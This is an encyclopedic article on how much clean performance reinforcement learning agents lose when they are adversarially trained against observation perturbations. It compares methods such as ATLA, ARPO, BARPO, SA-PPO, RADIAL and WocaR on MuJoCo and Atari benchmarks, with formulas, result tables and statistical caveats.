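# Measured clean-return penalties of adversarially trained reinforcement learning agents

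## What the clean-return penalty is and how it is calculated

The clean-return penalty is the share of ordinary performance that a program loses when it is trained to withstand tampering with its inputs, measured when nobody is tampering. It applies to programs trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Such programs control simulated robots, play video games and steer simulated cars. Many of them fail when someone tampers slightly with their inputs, and a common remedy is to train them against an opponent that does the tampering. This often makes a program more resistant to interference, but it may also make it worse at its ordinary job than a program trained without the opponent.

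### Agents, returns and adversaries

An agent is a program that, at each time step, receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy formally as a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, such as a game of Pong or a walk of up to 1,000 steps, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor slightly below one, but the scores in results tables are mostly undiscounted totals.

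Clean return, also called natural or nominal reward, is the average total reward per episode when nothing is perturbed. Attacked return is the same average when an adversary is attacking the agent. The penalty is measured against a standard agent, often labelled "vanilla", which is trained with the same base algorithm but without an adversary.

Adversarial training here means any training that optimises the agent against worst-case or learned disturbances. Some methods attack the agent while it trains. Others leave its interactions with the environment undisturbed and add a term that raises the loss (the quantity that training minimises) whenever a small shift in the observation would change the agent's action.

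Methods also differ in where the adversary intervenes. An observation adversary changes what the agent sees but not the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading. The error doesn't change the car's position, but the policy steers as if the car were somewhere else and may hit a wall. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary shift each coordinate of the observation by at most ε. They set ε to 0.075 on normalised sensor readings for a simulated one-legged robot, and to 1/255, one brightness level of an 8-bit pixel, for Atari games.

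An action adversary leaves the agent's observations unchanged but alters or replaces its commands before they take effect. A dynamics adversary pushes the robot's body or changes physical quantities such as mass and friction. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust training methods, classifies disturbances similarly and adds other types, such as delays between sensing and acting.

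A small example from Zhang and colleagues shows why robustness might reduce clean return. It has three states and two actions. The second action earns the reward in one state, and the first action earns it in the other two. A policy that matches its action to the state earns a reward at every step, for a discounted return of 100. If an adversary can report any state as any other, it can make that policy pick the wrong action every time and earn nothing. A policy that ignores the observation and picks either action with equal probability earns 50 with or without the attack, so its clean-return penalty is 50 percent.

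Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, doubt that the penalty is unavoidable in most practical tasks. If the adversary can only make changes that leave the best action the same, then some policy is optimal both with and without the attack, so the penalty can in principle be avoided. They still measured large penalties. Their explanation is that training against the strongest adversary tends to get stuck on safe, low-scoring policies, so the penalty comes from a failure to find a better policy rather than from the task itself.

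### Test beds and base algorithms

Much of the evidence comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a standard set of robots that learn to move forward. Hopper has one leg, and its policy turns 11 numbers describing its body into 3 motor commands. Walker2d and HalfCheetah each have 17 inputs and 6 motor commands. Ant, with 111 inputs, and Humanoid, with 376, are harder to train. A competent agent typically earns a few thousand points per episode. MuJoCo also has small tasks such as InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, and Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target.

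In Atari games, the agent sees screen images and chooses from a short list of joystick moves. Zhang and colleagues used Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. Each game has its own scoring scale. A perfect score in Pong is 21, while RoadRunner scores run to tens of thousands, so raw point losses cannot be averaged across games.

Driving simulators vary more. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) uses highway-v0, a simulated road on which the agent receives 25 numbers describing the motion of vehicles instead of a camera image. CarRacing, one of the tasks in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, provides a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels and requires continuous control. A track usually counts as solved at 900 points.

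Three base algorithms recur:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it needs a finite list of actions, as in Atari.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to output a single definite action, such as a set of joint torques, and a second network to score that action.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) outputs a probability distribution over actions and shifts it in limited steps towards actions that turned out better than expected.

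### The formula and its reference point

Let J_std be the clean return of the standard agent, J_rob the clean return of the adversarially trained agent, and J_ref a reference score that stands for no achievement. The penalty is

P = (J_std − J_rob) / (J_std − J_ref)

When J_ref is zero, P is the percentage of the standard agent's return that is lost. In HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues' standard agent earned 5,048 points and the agent they trained against the strongest adversary earned 1,412, so P is 3,636 / 5,048, or 72 percent. P is negative when the adversarially trained agent earns more than the standard agent. For example, an agent with 5,500 points would have a penalty of −10 percent against a standard agent with 5,000.

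J_ref can also be the score of a random policy or the worst possible policy. A nonzero J_ref multiplies the plain percentage by J_std / (J_std − J_ref). This makes little difference for most MuJoCo walkers, because random behaviour scores close to zero on a scale of thousands. Chen and colleagues give a score of −280 for a random HalfCheetah policy, and using that as J_ref lowers the 72 percent penalty to 68 percent.

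In Pong, the percentage penalty depends on the baseline score it is measured from. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points and the score is the difference, so results run from −21 to 21. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on attacked frames lowered the clean score from 21.0 to 10.1. Measured from zero, the loss is 10.9 / 21, or 52 percent. Measured from −21, the lowest possible score, it is 10.9 / 42, or 26 percent. The second figure better describes how much ability was lost, because even a score of zero means playing level with the opponent, which takes some skill. However, readers who divide the two scores in the table will get the first figure.

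Benchmarks that span many tasks normalise returns against a reference. Chen and colleagues convert each return R to 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), where R_min is usually a random policy's score and R_max is an expert's score or some other fixed score. The gap between two agents' normalised scores depends on the choice of R_max. Dividing that gap by the standard agent's normalised score cancels R_max and gives the penalty P with J_ref = R_min. Li and colleagues use the worst policy's return as the reference in a proof. They construct an environment where the adversarially trained policy's improvement over the worst policy is less than half the standard policy's, so P exceeds one half.

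The plain percentage does not work for tasks with negative returns. Reacher penalizes the agent for its distance from the target, so a perfect score is zero and every real score is negative. Zhang and colleagues' standard DDPG agent earned −4.37, and the one they attacked at every training step earned −5.71. With J_ref at zero, the formula gives 1.34 / (−4.37), or −31 percent, which looks like a gain even though the second agent is worse. Dropping the minus sign does not fix this, because the percentage would then grow without limit as the standard agent approached a perfect score, and a trivial drop from −0.1 to −0.2 would count as a loss of 100 percent. Setting J_ref to a floor, the return of a useless policy, fixes both problems. The strongest attack reduced the standard agent's return to about −28. Using that as a rough estimate of the floor, the loss is about 6 percent.

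A score ceiling can also distort the penalty, though less visibly. In InvertedPendulum, every DDPG agent in the same experiments, standard or adversarially trained, earned a clean return of exactly 1,000, the maximum for the task. Their penalties are therefore all zero, although their returns under attack range from 39 to 1,000. When the standard agent already has the maximum score, a robust agent can't score higher, even if its control has improved. Averaging such tasks with harder ones pulls the mean penalty towards zero.

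The penalty is easy to confuse with the drop under attack, which compares the same agent's returns with and without an attack. Li and colleagues define robustness as attacked return minus clean return, divided by clean return. In Ant, their standard agent fell from 5,381 points to −3,107 under the worst of six attacks. Their adversarially trained agent fell from 1,709 to 1,648, a drop of less than 4 percent. It therefore looks almost perfectly robust, although its clean-return penalty, measured against the standard agent, is 68 percent. An agent that has learned little has little return to lose, so a small drop under attack can accompany a penalty of any size. Some summary measures, such as the area under the return curve across attack budgets in Mohan and colleagues' library, combine clean and attacked returns into one number, which makes the penalty and the drop harder to tell apart.

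### How sure a measured penalty is

Each return is an average over a limited number of episodes, and episodes vary. Results tables often print a figure such as "5048 ± 526", where the second number is the standard deviation among single episodes. The uncertainty of the average, called the standard error, is smaller. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for it, s / √N, where s is the standard deviation and N is the number of observations.

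In Li and colleagues' comparison of published methods on HalfCheetah, the standard PPO agent averaged 5,048 points with a standard deviation of 526, and an agent trained with a robustness term in its loss averaged 4,780 with a standard deviation of 1,456, each over 50 episodes. The difference is 268 points, a penalty of 5.3 percent. The standard errors of the two averages are 526 / √50 = 74 and 1,456 / √50 = 206. If the averages are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(74² + 206²), or about 219 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −161 to 697 points. That is a penalty of roughly −3 to 14 percent, so the robustness term may not have reduced the score at all.

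If the averages and spreads stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 130 episodes per agent. For the 72 percent penalty from the same task, the interval already excludes zero, because the difference of 3,636 points has a standard error of only 76.

However, running more episodes only makes the score estimates for these particular networks more precise. Training begins from random weights and random early experience, so a second run of the same code produces a different network, sometimes a much better or worse one. Suppose that the scores of retrained agents have a standard deviation of 500 points under either method. The difference between one agent from each method then has a standard error of √(500² + 500² + 219²), about 740 points, or 15 percent of the standard agent's return. Even an infinite number of episodes would reduce it only to 707 points.

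This second source of error is why Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and its robust variant at least 15 times per environment, and why Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. Chen and colleagues used five training runs with 20 episodes per condition. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases, and warns that 30 can be too few when a few runs differ greatly from the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found substantial uncertainty in median scores even with 50 runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, calls for at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment before trusting confidence intervals computed by resampling the runs.

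For their DDPG agents, Zhang and colleagues reported the run with the median return under the strongest attack. This guards against reporting an unusually high or low return under attack, but the same run's clean return may not be typical of the method's clean returns.

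## Training directly on attacked observations in simulated robot tasks

The most direct way to make an agent withstand false observations is to train it on them, without changing the learning algorithm. In MuJoCo tasks, the measured loss of clean return from this training ranges from none to all of it.

### Gradient attacks during training

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, used this approach on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They started with DDPG agents that had already learned to move without interference, then continued training them under attack. DDPG suits this purpose because its second network, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. An attack can use these estimates to find observations that lead to bad actions. Each time step has four stages:

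1. The attack calculates how the critic's estimate changes with each coordinate of the observation. This gradient gives the direction in which a small shift lowers the estimate fastest.
2. It tries shifts of random length in that direction. For each one, it works out which action the agent would take and how the critic rates that action in the robot's true state.
3. The agent receives the observation with the lowest rating and acts on it.
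4. The simulator moves the robot on from its true state and returns a reward, and DDPG updates both networks as usual.

Pattanaik and colleagues scaled observations to run from 0 to 1 and set the attack magnitude to 0.03 for Hopper and 0.05 for HalfCheetah. They wanted to prepare agents for changed physics, such as different masses or friction. A misled agent makes wrong moves that put it in bad positions, so it gets practice in dealing with them. They tested the agents across a range of physical parameters, with 100 episodes per setting and four training runs. For both robots, they reported higher returns than standard DDPG trained for the same number of steps.

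They also claimed higher returns at the default, unperturbed parameters, which would mean a negative penalty. However, the claim appears in a figure caption next to the results for Mountain Car, a small task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The results are colour maps without numbers, so readers can't calculate a penalty for either robot.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in the first stage of the attack, which should search for a false observation that triggers a bad action in the true state. The original gradient also included a term for how the critic's estimate would change if the robot were actually in a different state, but an observation adversary can't move the robot. The second stage partly compensates by rating each action in the true state, but the search direction is still slightly wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed the extra term and found that the attack succeeded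 more often.

### Two later experiments with opposite results

Zhang and colleagues also tried this kind of training with PPO, attacking either half or all of the training steps, but the agents learned almost nothing. A year later, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), largely the same group tried Pattanaik and colleagues' method again as a comparison for a new one. This time the agents kept most of their clean return.

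| Experiment | Task | Clean return, standard PPO | Clean return, trained under attack | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, half of steps attacked | Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 95% |
| 2020, all steps attacked | Hopper | 3,168 | 6 | 100% |
| 2020, half of steps attacked | Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | 100% |
| 2020, all steps attacked | Walker2d | 4,620 | −113 | 102% |
| 2020, half of steps attacked | Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 96% |
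| 2020, all steps attacked | Humanoid | 5,271 | 141 | 97% |
| 2021 | Hopper | 3,167 | 2,755 | 13% |
| 2021 | Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,058 | 9% |
| 2021 | Ant | 5,687 | 3,469 | 39% |
| 2021 | HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,241 | 26% |

The two Hopper experiments used the same budget of 0.075, and their standard agents scored almost the same. The difference between a penalty of at least 95 percent and one of 13 percent must therefore come from how the group set up the training under attack.

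The 2020 version is known to differ from the 2017 method in the quantity its attack tried to lower. PPO learns V(s), the expected future reward from state s without specifying the next action, rather than Q(s, a). The 2020 attack therefore searched within its budget for the observation with the lowest V. Such an observation makes the agent's situation look as bad as possible, for example by showing a robot leaning slightly further than it really is, but the agent's response may still be a reasonable action in the true situation. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this mismatch themselves, and the attack was weak when they used it on finished agents. Their standard Walker2d agent still earned 4,589 of its 4,620 points.

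It is therefore odd that training against such a weak attack ruined the agents. One possible reason is a feedback loop. Early in training, the estimates of V are mostly wrong, and the attack uses them to choose the observations the policy learns from. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Their DDPG agents, which do have a Q to attack, kept between a quarter and three quarters of their clean return on three walking robots even when every step was attacked. This fits the idea that attacking V was part of the problem, but DDPG and PPO differ in many other ways.

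The starting point may also matter. Pattanaik and colleagues attacked agents that could already walk, whereas the description of the 2020 experiment mentions no earlier training. Learning to walk from false observations is harder than adjusting to them afterward. Pattanaik and colleagues also bounded the overall length of the shift, while Zhang and colleagues bounded each coordinate separately. On Hopper's 11 coordinates, a bound of 0.075 each allows an overall length of up to 0.075 × √11, or about 0.25. This can't be compared directly with 0.03, because the two groups scaled their observations differently.

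In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues don't comment on the 2020 collapse, and they don't specify whether their new version attacked V or Q, or what share of the training steps it attacked. They trained 21 agents per setting and reported the one with median robustness, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the new result. Bad luck is also an unlikely cause of the 2020 collapse, since it occurred on all three robots and at both attack rates.

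Some of the 2021 figures are uncertain. With 50 episodes per agent, the 95 percent interval for the Walker2d penalty runs from about zero to 19 percent. The attack-trained agents' clean returns on Walker2d and Ant also have exactly the same means and standard deviations as their returns under one of the attacks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The Hopper and HalfCheetah rows don't have this duplication.

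Training on gradient attacks also gave little protection. Under the strongest attack available, the attack-trained agents earned less than standard PPO on Hopper (291 points against 636) and Walker2d (733 against 1,086). They also earned less on these two robots without an attack. Under attack, they did better than standard PPO on HalfCheetah (447 against −660) and on Ant, where both agents had negative returns.

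### Learning the perturbation with a second network

Zhang and colleagues blamed the poor protection on weak attacks and replaced the gradient calculation with a second neural network that learns how to mislead the agent. They called the method ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. It aims at the max-min objective

max over π of min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the agent draws each action from π(· | ν(s))

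Here π is the agent's policy, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor. The adversary ν replaces each true state s with an observation ν(s) that differs from s by at most ε in any coordinate. The inner minimum is the return under the most harmful adversary within this limit, and the agent is trained to maximize it. Standard training is the special case in which ν(s) always equals s.

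The method works because finding the worst adversary for a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent is part of the environment. The adversary observes the true state, chooses how to shift the agent's observation, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it without access to the agent's gradients. On HalfCheetah, the best earlier attack cut a standard agent's return from 7,117 to 489 points, while a learned adversary cut it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

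ATLA trains the two networks in turns:

1. The adversary stays fixed while the agent acts on perturbed observations for one batch of experience. PPO then updates the agent.
2. The agent stays fixed while the adversary perturbs its observations for another batch. The method clips each shift to the budget, and PPO updates the adversary.
3. The cycle repeats until training ends.

In the first step, the agent has to learn from the perturbed observations it acted on, so it trains on clean observations only when the adversary leaves them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that updating the agent with the true states instead gave worse results.

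The table shows their results for feedforward networks, which see only the current observation. Each attacked return is the lowest across six types of attack.

| Task | ε | Clean return, standard PPO | Clean return, ATLA | Penalty | Attacked return, standard PPO | Attacked return, ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,559 | 19% | 636 | 976 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,138 | 30% | 1,086 | 2,213 |
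| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 4,894 | 14% | −872 | 33 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,417 | 24% | −660 | 2,170 |

Unlike training with gradient attacks, this training improved the return under attack on every robot. Its clean-return penalty was larger than the gradient method's on Hopper and Walker2d but smaller on Ant and HalfCheetah, so a stronger adversary didn't always lead to a larger penalty.

The penalties might be larger if both agents had trained for equally long. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, ATLA trained for 5 million steps and standard PPO for only 2 million. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA longer because training with an adversary takes more steps to converge, and they noted that extra steps could slightly raise the standard agent's clean return. If the 5 million steps include those used to train the adversary, the agent itself learned from only about 2.5 million, which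 is close to standard PPO's total. On Ant, where the penalty was smallest, both methods trained for 10 million steps.

Part of the loss may come from the agents' lack of memory. When the adversary can make two different states look the same, the agent can't distinguish them from the current observation alone, but earlier observations can help. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with a goal and several traps, where the adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The best policy without memory walked into traps forever, even though it used no neural network and had no approximation error. A controller with eight internal memory states earned a nearly perfect score against the same adversary. ATLA agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, also earned more clean return than feedforward ones on all four robots.

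### Larger losses from max-min training

Li and colleagues used the same objective, base algorithm and budgets but measured much larger penalties. Agents trained with their max-min method, adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO), earned 32 percent less clean return than the standard agent on Hopper, 55 percent less on Walker2d, 68 percent less on Ant and, as calculated earlier, 72 percent less on HalfCheetah.

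The ARPO agents became more robust. Under the worst of six attacks, they earned between 1,001 and 1,648 points on the four robots, while standard PPO agents earned at most 336 and had negative returns on HalfCheetah and Ant.

The comparison with ATLA suggests that max-min training need not reduce clean returns this much. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, ATLA's agents had higher returns than ARPO's, both clean and under the worst attack, although the two groups didn't use exactly the same attacks. ATLA's HalfCheetah agent scored 5,417 points, more than the 5,048 of Li and colleagues' standard agent. Measured against that baseline, its 24 percent penalty would become a 7 percent gain.

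### The optimisation-landscape explanation

Li and colleagues explain why ARPO gets stuck on low-scoring policies by treating training as a climb through a landscape. Each point is a possible policy, and its height is the return that training tries to increase. The height is the clean return in standard training, while in max-min training it is the return under the strongest attack, which can't exceed the clean return.

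The strongest adversary sharply lowers the height of fragile policies in this landscape but barely changes that of robust ones. This creates valleys that leave the robust policies on separate hills, some of them low. Training follows the local slope upwards, so an agent that starts near a low hill can end up on top of it. A much better robust policy may exist across a valley, but every path towards it first leads down. Li and colleagues call these low hilltops sticky.

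To support this account, they prove that max-min training converges to a policy where the slope is zero, which may be far from the best one. Standard training has the same limitation, so this result alone doesn't explain why max-min training does worse. They also construct an environment in which removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies into separate pieces. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, max-min training led about a third of the starting policies to a poor solution.

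These results show that the trap can exist, but not how common it is in a task like HalfCheetah, where the policy is a neural network with thousands of weights. The convergence proof also relies on assumptions that such networks may not satisfy. It requires the gradients to change smoothly and the estimated return to be strongly convex near the adversary's solution, meaning that it rises in a clear bowl shape around the most harmful shift. The proof also assumes that the adversary used in training comes close to the strongest one.

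The claim that the penalty is avoidable in principle also depends on the adversary never changing the best action. That assumption is reasonable in a game with a few joystick moves, where the best move usually stays the same when the image changes slightly. A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so even a small change in its posture may slightly change the best torque. The experiments used fixed budgets of 0.05 to 0.15, which can allow shifts that change the best action. Some of the penalty could then be unavoidable, although a slightly wrong torque may reduce return very little.

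### A weaker training adversary

If the strongest adversary creates the valleys, a weaker one should make them shallower. Li and colleagues tested this idea with a method called BARPO, the bilevel version of ARPO. "Bilevel" means that the agent and the adversary pursue different goals. The agent still maximises its return on perturbed observations, but the adversary no longer minimises that return. It selects the observation within the budget that changes the agent's action probabilities the most:

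ν(s) = the allowed observation s′ that maximises KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | s′))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. This adversary ignores consequences, so it may make the agent swap one good action for another, which does no harm, whereas the strongest adversary looks for changes that do lasting damage. Li and colleagues prove that a large KL divergence still indicates a harmful attack, but only when the perturbations barely change the policy and the adversary improves its attack in small gradient steps.

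The weaker adversary can still do a lot of damage. An attack based on the same principle reduced the standard HalfCheetah agent's score from 5,048 to 918, while the most harmful attack in the comparison reduced it to −213.

The full method also includes the standard PPO objective on clean observations, which Li and colleagues call guidance. They ran each adversary with and without this term, so its effect can be separated from the adversary's. The table gives the clean-return penalties relative to their standard PPO agent, with gains as negative numbers. The figures for the KL adversary alone are approximate because they come from the reported percentage improvements over ARPO.

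| Task | Strongest adversary (ARPO) | KL adversary | Strongest adversary + clean term | KL adversary + clean term (BARPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32% | −19% | −20% | −20% |
| Walker2d | 55% | 8% | 10% | −2% |
| HalfCheetah | 72% | 28% | 1% | 4% |
| Ant | 68% | 32% | 0% | 7% |

Changing only the adversary removed the penalty on Hopper and most of it on Walker2d, and cut it by more than half on the other two robots, as expected under the landscape explanation. But a weaker adversary isn't necessary for a high clean return. Keeping the strongest adversary and adding the clean term worked at least as well on every robot except Walker2d, where the penalty was 10 percent instead of 8.

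The KL adversary's main benefit is higher return under attack. With the clean term included, replacing the strongest adversary with the KL adversary raised the worst attacked return from 1,086 to 3,181 points on HalfCheetah and from 1,185 to 2,825 on Ant. The improvements were 19 percent on Hopper and 8 percent on Walker2d. In return for the much larger gains on HalfCheetah and Ant, BARPO's clean return on those two tasks was a few percent lower.

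BARPO's remaining penalties are small compared with their uncertainty. On Ant, the penalty is 7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of zero to 13 percent because the standard agent's returns varied so much between episodes. On HalfCheetah, it is 4 percent, with an interval of 1 to 7 percent. Accounting for differences between training runs would widen both intervals. The 20 percent gain on Hopper is too large to be episode noise, but it may be partly due to a weak baseline. The standard agent averaged 3,081 points with a standard deviation of 638, while BARPO averaged 3,684 with a standard deviation of 20.

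### Whether the agents really get stuck

The best evidence that ARPO gets stuck is its poor performance on the objective it optimizes, which is return under the worst attack. BARPO's agents earned more than ARPO's under the worst attack on all four robots, with 3,181 points against 1,079 on HalfCheetah, so better policies exist by this measure and ARPO failed to find them. BARPO also recovered clean return without giving up attacked return, which suggests that robustness does not require penalties as large as ARPO's.

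This evidence doesn't show that valleys cause the failure. ARPO may instead need more training, since Zhang and colleagues found that agents converge more slowly when they train with an adversary. Training ARPO for much longer, or starting it from a finished BARPO agent, could help distinguish the two explanations. If ARPO kept the BARPO agent's better policy, the problem would be reaching that policy. If it moved away, the cause would have to be something else, such as noisy gradients or a poor approximation of the strongest adversary.

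The Hopper results suggest another possible cause. Li and colleagues' ARPO agent earned 2,101 points on clean observations but 3,156 under one of the weaker attacks, slightly more than the standard agent's clean return. Similarly, the ATLA agent earned 2,559 points on clean observations and 3,497 under a similar attack. If the two figures in each pair come from the same network, the differences are far too large to come from random variation between episodes. These agents could evidently hop well, but they did better when an attack disturbed their observations.

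This is likely because they had learned almost entirely from perturbed observations, so clean ones were slightly unfamiliar. Part of the Hopper penalty would then come from a mismatch between training and testing, and adding clean observations to the training should remove that part. Consistent with this, adding the clean term turned ARPO's 32 percent loss on Hopper into a 20 percent gain. But on HalfCheetah, the ARPO agent earned about 1,400 points both on clean observations and under the three mildest attacks. That agent had learned a poor way of running, so the landscape explanation fits it better.

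## Adding a robustness term to the loss in simulated robot tasks

Adding a term to the loss that accounts for how an adversary could have shifted the recorded observations can teach agents to resist false observations without ever acting on one. The agents train on the same kind of observations they meet in a clean test, which avoids the mismatch that seemed to hurt ATLA and ARPO on Hopper. The papers that introduced these methods report mostly small clean-return penalties and many gains.

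### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues proposed such a term in 2020, alongside the experiments in which training on attacked observations failed. They called the method SA, for state-adversarial, and combined it with PPO and DDPG, as well as with DQN for Atari games. Its starting point is a bound on how much return an attack can take away. Let V(s) again be the policy's expected return from state s, and V_adv(s) the same quantity under the strongest observation adversary. Then

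max over s of [V(s) − V_adv(s)] ≤ α × max over s and s′ of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | s′))

where s′ is any observation within the budget ε of s. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The factor α equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward in one step. So if no allowed shift changes the action probabilities much, no attack can do much damage.

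The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although the discounted return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if D_TV stays below about 0.005 in every state. It also limits the drop under attack, not the clean-return penalty. For the random policy in the three-state example, the bound is zero but the clean-return penalty is 50 percent.

For robots, PPO's policy network outputs a mean command μ(s) for each motor, and the agent adds random Gaussian noise with a covariance matrix C that doesn't depend on the state. For such policies, the KL divergence is easy to calculate and gives an upper limit on D_TV. This leads to the SA-PPO term:

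R_PPO = ½ × sum over s of max over s′ of (μ(s′) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(s′) − μ(s))

With a single motor, each state adds to R_PPO half the squared change in the mean command, divided by the noise variance. If an allowed shift can move the command from 0.2 to 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the state adds ½ × 0.3² / 0.3² = 0.5. Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus κ × R_PPO, so a larger κ puts more weight on robustness. Zhang and colleagues chose κ from six values between 0.003 and 1.

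With DDPG's single definite actions, D_TV would be 1 even for a tiny difference, because two different actions don't overlap at all. Zhang and colleagues got around this by imagining Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each action. For small differences, D_TV is then proportional to the distance between the two actions, which gives the SA-DDPG term:

R_DDPG = √(2/π) × (1/σ) × sum over s of max over s′ of ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖

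### Finding or bounding the worst shift

Both terms require searching, at every recorded state, for the shift that changes the action most. Ordinary gradient ascent can't start from the true observation because the change in action is at its minimum of zero there, so the slope is also zero. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search off the flat starting point. The search ends at an actual observation within the budget, but it may miss one that changes the action more, so it can underestimate the largest change.

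Convex relaxation instead calculates an upper limit on the change over all allowed observations. The true maximum change is guaranteed not to exceed this limit, and training lowers the limit. The calculation takes a constant factor longer than running the network normally.

The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ and each input can shift by 0.1, its output can shift by up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 in either direction. The next layer treats the ranges of its inputs as independent, although a single shift in the observation usually can't push every neuron to its extreme at once. The final range is often too wide as a result, so training may suppress responses that no real attack could exploit.

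### Taking the quality of actions into account

The SA terms penalise a change from one good action to another as much as an equally large change to a bad one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, used information about which actions had worked. Their method, RADIAL, minimises a weighted sum:

L = κ × L_standard + (1 − κ) × L_worst

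Here κ works in the opposite direction from the κ in SA-PPO. A value of 1 gives standard training, and lower values put more weight on robustness. Oikarinen and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for all their MuJoCo tasks.

L_worst is a pessimistic version of the PPO loss, which depends on each recorded action's advantage A, or how much better it turned out than expected. RADIAL calculates L_worst in three steps:

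1. Interval bounds give the range of mean commands that the policy could output for any observation within the budget.
2. This range gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of the recorded action.
3. The PPO formula uses the lower limit if A is zero or positive and the upper limit if A is negative.

The result is an upper bound on the PPO loss under any allowed shift in the observation. Reducing this bound makes good actions likely and bad ones unlikely, even for the worst allowed observation. Training is standard for the first quarter, and then the allowed shift grows gradually to its full size.

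Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that an attack's long-term effects matter too. Their example is a choice between two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A policy that takes the route near the bomb may change its actions very little under attack, but even a small change can be fatal. Max-min training can teach an agent to avoid such places, but it usually needs extra experience to train the adversary.

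Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), estimates the long-term damage without training an adversary. It adds a second critic, Q_worst, which estimates the future reward if an adversary attacks at every later step. For a recorded step with reward r that leads to state s′, Q_worst learns to predict

r + γ × min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that an adversary could trigger in s′ by shifting the observation. This critic uses the worst action in that set instead of the policy's own action, which an ordinary critic would use. Liang and colleagues prove that repeating the update with the exact set converges to the value under the strongest attack. In practice, they use convex relaxation to find a somewhat larger set, so the critic should tend to underestimate that value. They search the set with 50 gradient steps, which takes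 18 percent of the training time.

WocaR-PPO adds κ_wst × Q_worst to the advantage, so a larger κ_wst favours actions with a high value under attack. It also uses the SA penalty on changes in the action and weights it more heavily in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

### Clean returns in the original papers

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for both ways of solving the inner maximum. Numbers after ± are standard deviations between episodes.

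| Base algorithm and task | Standard agent | SA with SGLD | Penalty | SA with convex relaxation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 ± 542 | 3,523 ± 329 | −11% | 3,704 ± 2 | −17% |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 ± 38 | 4,912 ± 189 | −6% | 4,487 ± 61 | 3% |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 ± 1,074 | 6,624 ± 26 | −26% | 6,401 ± 157 | −21% |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 ± 762 | 3,068 ± 223 | 7% | 3,128 ± 453 | 5% |
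| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 ± 850 | 2,186 ± 534 | −47% | 2,254 ± 430 | −52% |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 ± 1,418 | 3,318 ± 680 | −77% | 4,540 ± 1,562 | −143% |

On the two small DDPG tasks, the SA agents lost no clean return on InvertedPendulum and about 4 percent on Reacher, measured from the floor of −28 used earlier.

The robustness term also raised returns under attack, which is its main purpose. Under the worst of five attacks, SA-PPO with SGLD scored 6,074 points on Humanoid, compared with 884 for standard PPO. On Hopper and Walker2d, it scored about two to three times as much as the standard agent.

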